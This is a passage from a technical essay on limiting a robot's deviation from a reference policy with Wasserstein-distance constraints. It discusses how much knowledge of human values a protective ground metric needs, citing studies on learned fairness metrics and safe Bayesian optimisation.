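| Information shown | Answers of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
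| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. They rely mostly on American law and moral argument. For example, if a system classed a Black defendant as high-risk and an otherwise identical white defendant as low-risk, almost everyone would call it unfair, but a metric that included race might not count the two as similar. This is a good argument, but it derives the metric from a judgment about fairness, as Fleisher said one must.

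The first row of the table also poses a difficulty for the method, because participants accepted more than half of the differences between supposedly similar defendants even without demographic information. Either they did not think the defendants were so similar, or they did not think similar defendants must get similar predictions.

### Whether likeness is easier to judge than value

Supporters of learned metrics can reply that people recognise similarity more reliably than they can say what they value. Ilvento treats fairness as something that people can identify but not necessarily describe. An owner who can't say how much a cup is worth may still be sure that a chipped cup is more like a whole one than like a heap of shards.

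Bobu and colleagues' user study gives this reply some support, since answers from nine people helped to predict the preferences of a tenth. But it does not show that people judge likeness better than value. The researchers compared similarity questions with preference questions only in simulation, where the simulated person always used the right features. In the study with real people, the baseline was a random network. Comparing things may be easier than giving numbers, but people can also compare values, for example by saying which of two accidents is worse.

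Nguyen and colleagues' participants seem to have found a direct question about values easier to answer than questions about pairs. When asked which features a prediction model should use, only 6.0% chose race, 17.5% sex and 35.5% age, whereas their judgments of pairs showed no clear effect of any of the three. The two questions differ, because a feature can be unsuitable for predicting crime and still be useful for checking predictions, but the direct question gave a much clearer answer.

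The reply also depends on how people judge similarity. If they go by appearance, the metric may put a serious harm close to normal operation. If they go by how much a difference would matter to them, their answers already contain information about their values. The designer can encourage the second kind of answer by asking which two kitchens the owner would be equally happy to come home to. Asking for such comparisons can still save work, because the owner compares only a few kitchens at a time and never has to write a utility function.

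The people who write the questions also have to include the right cases. If raters see photographs of three tidy kitchens, one of which is filling with gas, they have no reason to pick that kitchen as the odd one out because the gas isn't visible.

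## How much knowledge of values a useful metric needs

People's judgments can supply a ground metric, but only for the outcomes they have judged, so it matters how many judgments a designer needs and how precise they must be. According to the strong conclusion, a metric that makes a limit both safe and useful requires as much knowledge of values as a utility function that is safe to maximise. One way to test this is to work out what a designer must know about the owner's losses to build different metrics.

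A metric is protective if no two outcomes differ in utility by more than their distance. $L$ is then at most one, so a distance limit of 6 keeps the expected loss in the kitchen to at most 6 minutes. Many metrics are protective, and some require far more knowledge of values than others.

### Distances equal to differences in utility

The smallest protective metric sets every distance equal to the difference in utility:

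$$d_u(x,y)=|u(x)-u(y)|.$$

Two equally good outcomes are then at distance zero, which is harmless because swapping them makes the result no better or worse. Anyone who knows all these distances can recover the utility function almost completely. The following short proof is original.

Pick two outcomes $a$ and $b$ that are as far apart as any pair. One of them must be the best outcome and the other the worst, because no pair differs more in utility. The utility of every other outcome $x$ lies between theirs, so

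$$u(x)=u(a)+s\,d_u(a,x),$$

where $s$ is $-1$ for every $x$ if $a$ is the best outcome and $+1$ for every $x$ if $a$ is the worst. Only the constant $u(a)$ and the sign $s$ remain unknown. The constant makes no difference to any decision.

For the cup, the distances are 1 between shelf and counter, 600 between shelf and broken, and 599 between counter and broken. Shelf and broken are furthest apart, so the losses for shelf, counter and broken are either 0, 1 and 600 or 600, 599 and 0. Knowing whether the owner prefers a whole cup to a broken one is enough to tell which.

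The designer can build a metric without measuring the distance between every pair. Ilvento uses only the distances to a single representative $r$, setting the distance between $x$ and $y$ to $|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|$. In general this underestimates distances, because it gives zero for two people equally far from the representative, who could be identical or up to twice that far apart. But if $r$ is the best or the worst outcome, the formula gives $d_u$ exactly. For 1,000 outcomes, the designer then needs only 999 distances, as many numbers as a utility function needs once its constant is fixed.

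Because the distance has no sign, it limits improvements as well as losses. Suppose the reference policy leaves the cup dirty, and washing it would save the owner 10 minutes. The clean cup is at distance 10, so a limit of 6 lets the robot wash it in only 60% of cases. The designer could count only losses by replacing the distance with $\max(u(x)-u(y),0)$ for a move from $x$ to $y$. But this quantity also shows which outcomes are better, so the designer would have specified the whole utility function.

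### One number for all distances

At the other extreme, a metric with equal distances is protective if each distance equals the worst possible loss, which is 600 minutes for the cup. Building this metric requires knowing only that loss.

A designer can bound differences in value without even that number. Castro and colleagues mention the metric that puts any two different states infinitely far apart, which bounds every difference in value but is "completely uninformative". Under that metric, a limit on the Wasserstein distance rules out any change in the outcomes.

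The designer can use rough knowledge of values, which is more than one number but less than a full utility function. The table compares four protective metrics for the cup, each with a limit of 6.

| Distance from shelf to counter | Distance from shelf to broken cup | What the designer has to know | Highest probability of using the counter | Highest probability of breaking the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
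| Infinite | Infinite | Nothing about losses | 0% | 0% |
| 600 | 600 | No loss exceeds 600 minutes | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 600 | Also that moving the cup costs at most 10 minutes | 60% | 1% |
| 1 | 600 | The exact loss from each outcome | 100% | 1% |

The last three metrics give the same protection against breakages, but the robot can use the counter 100 times as often with the exact metric as with equal distances, so knowledge of values gives it more freedom to act. If safety stays fixed, the robot becomes more useful only as the metric becomes less objective, and the table quantifies this conflict between Shah's three requirements.

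### Upper bounds on losses

The designer can let the robot use the counter every time without knowing the exact metric. Any distance up to 6 would do, so the designer only needs to know that moving the cup takes at most 6 minutes of the owner's time. The exact figure matters only if the robot will also make other changes, because a distance of 6 uses up the whole limit while a distance of 1 leaves 5 minutes to spare.

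This works for any number of outcomes. Suppose the reference policy always produces the best outcome, and the designer has an upper bound $m(x)$ on the loss from each outcome $x$, with $m=0$ for the best one. Then set

$$d(x,y)=\max\big(m(x),m(y)\big)$$

for any two different outcomes. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, since a detour through $z$ costs at least $m(x)$ on one leg plus $m(y)$ on the other. They are also protective, because two losses cannot differ by more than the larger one. With bounds of 10 and 600, this construction gives the third metric in the table.

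The bounds can be rough. If a designer rounds each loss up to the next power of ten, each distance from the reference outcome is at most ten times its exact value, so the robot keeps at least a tenth of the freedom it would have with the exact metric. For losses between 1 minute and 10 million minutes, the designer would sort each outcome into one of eight classes. The 6-million-minute fire would go into the highest class, and the robot could cause it at most once in about 1.7 million runs, instead of once in a million.

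The designer needs less precision than a utility function contains, but still has to write something very similar to one. If the reference policy always leaves the cup on the shelf, there is only one transport plan, and

$$W_1(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x P(x)\,d(\text{shelf},x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under the new policy. Subtracting $\beta W_1$ from the reward is therefore the same as subtracting a loss of $\beta\,d(\text{shelf},x)$ for each outcome. A designer with upper bounds on the losses could put them straight into the reward and train exactly the same policy. In this case a safe metric and a safe utility function do take the same knowledge, as the strong conclusion claims, but neither takes a precise account of what people value.

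The Wasserstein distance saves the designer more work if the reference policy's outcomes vary. It does not penalize a robot for breaking eggs as often as the cook it imitates, whereas a loss function would penalize every broken egg unless the designer made an exception. The designer therefore needs bounds only for changes that become more or less common than under the reference policy.

### What a list of relevant features is worth

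Liu and colleagues measured a similar relationship between knowledge and performance by comparing their chi-squared method with and without a list of relevant features. The list contained the features of the proxy reward, so it left out commute time in the traffic simulator and political cost in the pandemic simulator.

The table gives each policy's true reward and its lowest reward over each of two sets of candidate reward functions. One set uses only the listed features, and the other uses the features of the true reward. The reference policy scores zero on every measure.

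| Simulator and method | True reward | Worst case, listed features | Worst case, true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no list | 12.70 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, list | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, no list | 1.25 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic, list | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

A positive worst case means the policy improves on the reference policy under every reward in the set. Only the policies trained with a list achieved this, and they lost the guarantee once the reward could depend on features missing from the list. In traffic, the incomplete list then gave a lower worst case than no list, but in the pandemic simulator it still gave a higher one. Partial knowledge can therefore help, but the designer can't tell from the list whether it leaves something out.

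The true rewards are weaker evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which uses no list, reached a true reward of 16.91 in the traffic simulator, slightly more than the method with the list. Its worst case over the listed features was much lower, at −0.69.

### Distances that are too long or too short

Since a limit of $\delta$ lets the robot cause an outcome at distance $d$ with probability up to $\delta/d$, the expected loss from an outcome with loss $\ell$ can reach

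$$\delta\,\frac{\ell}{d},$$

though never more than $\ell$. With the broken cup at 6,000 instead of 600, the robot can break it in only 0.1% of cases, for an expected loss of 0.6 minutes. With the broken cup at 60, it can break it in 10% of cases, for a loss of 60 minutes. Distances that are too long therefore waste usefulness, while distances that are too short let harm through. The second error matters only for losses larger than the limit, since a robot that moves the cup to the counter every time still costs the owner just one minute.

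One short distance can also shorten others. Suppose a designer puts an open gas tap at distance 5 from a normal kitchen because the tap is easy to close, and a fire at distance 5 from the open tap because a spark is enough to start one. By the triangle inequality, the fire can then be at most 10 from the normal kitchen. If the designer has also set that distance to 6 million, the three numbers are inconsistent. Software that fixes this by lowering the largest number would remove the protection against fires, so a cautious designer should raise one of the smaller numbers instead.

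Research on safe Bayesian optimisation shows that setting a bound too low can be much more serious than setting it too high. In this field, an algorithm tunes a device, such as a robot's controller or a brain stimulator, by trying different settings, and it must avoid any whose performance falls below a safety threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and tries others only if they are close enough to those. The algorithm needs an upper bound on a norm, a number that measures how strongly the performance function can vary. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran a standard algorithm of this kind 10,000 times on an artificial performance function. No run crossed the threshold when the algorithm used the true norm, but 1,338 did when the bound was too low. A bound that is far too high keeps the algorithm safe, but it may get stuck and never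 try anything new.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues describe the same asymmetry and try to estimate the bound from data. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound high enough to cover most of them. Their guarantee assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. A designer who estimated losses from ordinary kitchen accidents would be making a similar assumption, and a fire that caused a loss 10,000 times as large as a broken cup would violate it. Tokmak and colleagues also use separate bounds for separate regions, so the algorithm can explore more freely where the function varies little. The metric with distances of 10 and 600 gives the robot more freedom for the same reason.

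Choosing a very high bound doesn't solve the problem, because users may not know what counts as high. Fiedler and colleagues point out that nobody currently knows how to derive a bound on the norm from realistic knowledge of a device. They argue that safety should depend only on assumptions practitioners can interpret, and propose an algorithm that replaces the norm bound with a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error. This is a good reason to express a ground metric in units such as minutes of work. An owner can judge whether a broken cup might be worse than losing 600 minutes of work, but probably not whether a distance of 0.4 between two word embeddings is large enough.

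### Taking the largest distance over several metrics

Since short distances are the dangerous ones, a designer who is unsure which of several metrics is right can hedge in the same way as for an owner who can't compare a photograph with a cup, by using the largest distance for each pair:

$$D(x,y)=\max_i d_i(x,y).$$

To check the triangle inequality, let $d_i$ be the candidate that gives the largest distance between $x$ and $y$. Then for any third outcome $z$,

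$$D(x,y)=d_i(x,y)\le d_i(x,z)+d_i(z,y)\le D(x,z)+D(z,y).$$

$D$ is therefore a metric, and it is protective if any candidate is, so the designer doesn't have to know which one is right. Ilvento calls the same operation "maxmerge" and uses it to combine metrics built from different representatives.

The designer could instead calculate a separate Wasserstein distance for each candidate and limit the largest. *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026) proves, for a family of Euclidean-type ground metrics, that the largest Wasserstein distance over a set of them is itself a distance, using an argument that Paty and Cuturi used in 2019. This limit is never stricter than one based on $D$, and it protects every utility function for which some single candidate is protective.

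The two limits differ for an owner whose concerns no single candidate covers. Suppose that in one candidate a broken cup has a distance of 600 and a lost photograph has a distance of 1, and that another candidate reverses these distances. With a limit of 6 on each separate Wasserstein distance, the robot can break the cup in almost 1% of cases and lose the photograph in almost another 1%. If either accident loses the owner 600 minutes, the expected loss is nearly 12 minutes. With the same limit on $D$, the two accidents together can happen in at most 1% of cases, so the expected loss is at most 6 minutes. A designer who suspects that each of several candidates is partly right should therefore combine the ground distances before calculating the Wasserstein distance.

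### Harms that every candidate overlooks

Taking the largest distance doesn't help when every candidate places a harm close to normal operation. If all the candidates put a gas leak at distance 1, so does $D$, and with a limit of 6 the robot can cause a leak every time.

Adding candidates also makes the limit stricter. Suppose each candidate, independently of the others, wrongly gives 10% of harmless changes a distance equal to the worst loss. Only about 35% of harmless changes still have a short distance with ten candidates, and only about 0.5% with 50. The metric is then nearly the one with equal distances, and most of the knowledge in the candidates no longer gives the robot any freedom.

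Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they guarded against more reward functions. In the traffic simulator, their policy earned a true reward of −750 when they assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the proxy and the true reward. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 allows more extreme reward functions, and the policy then earned −1,428, worse than the reference policy's −1,004 in their tests. They attribute poor results at low correlations to excessive caution. But the most cautious policy would have copied the reference policy and earned −1,004, so imperfect training probably contributed too.

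The designer can at least cap the distances at the worst possible loss. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) proves that replacing every distance above a cap with the cap itself still gives a metric. If the cap is the worst possible loss, a protective metric also remains protective, because no two outcomes can differ by more than that. For example, at 15 minutes per centimetre, the counter is 1,500 minutes from the shelf. A cap of 600 minutes lets the robot use the counter in 1% of cases instead of 0.4%.

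The designer can also use the worst loss as the default distance and shorten it only for changes that someone has judged to be less harmful. The designer then needs to know only how bad the worst catastrophe could be and which changes the robot should be free to make, without having to think of every catastrophe. Gas leaks stay as far away as fires even if nobody has judged them. The default also restricts harmless changes that nobody has judged, so the robot can hardly use a new dishwasher until someone has judged that change.

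Even this default depends on how the designer describes outcomes. If the designer approves "cup on the counter" and the description doesn't mention gas, the approval also covers kitchens where gas is leaking.
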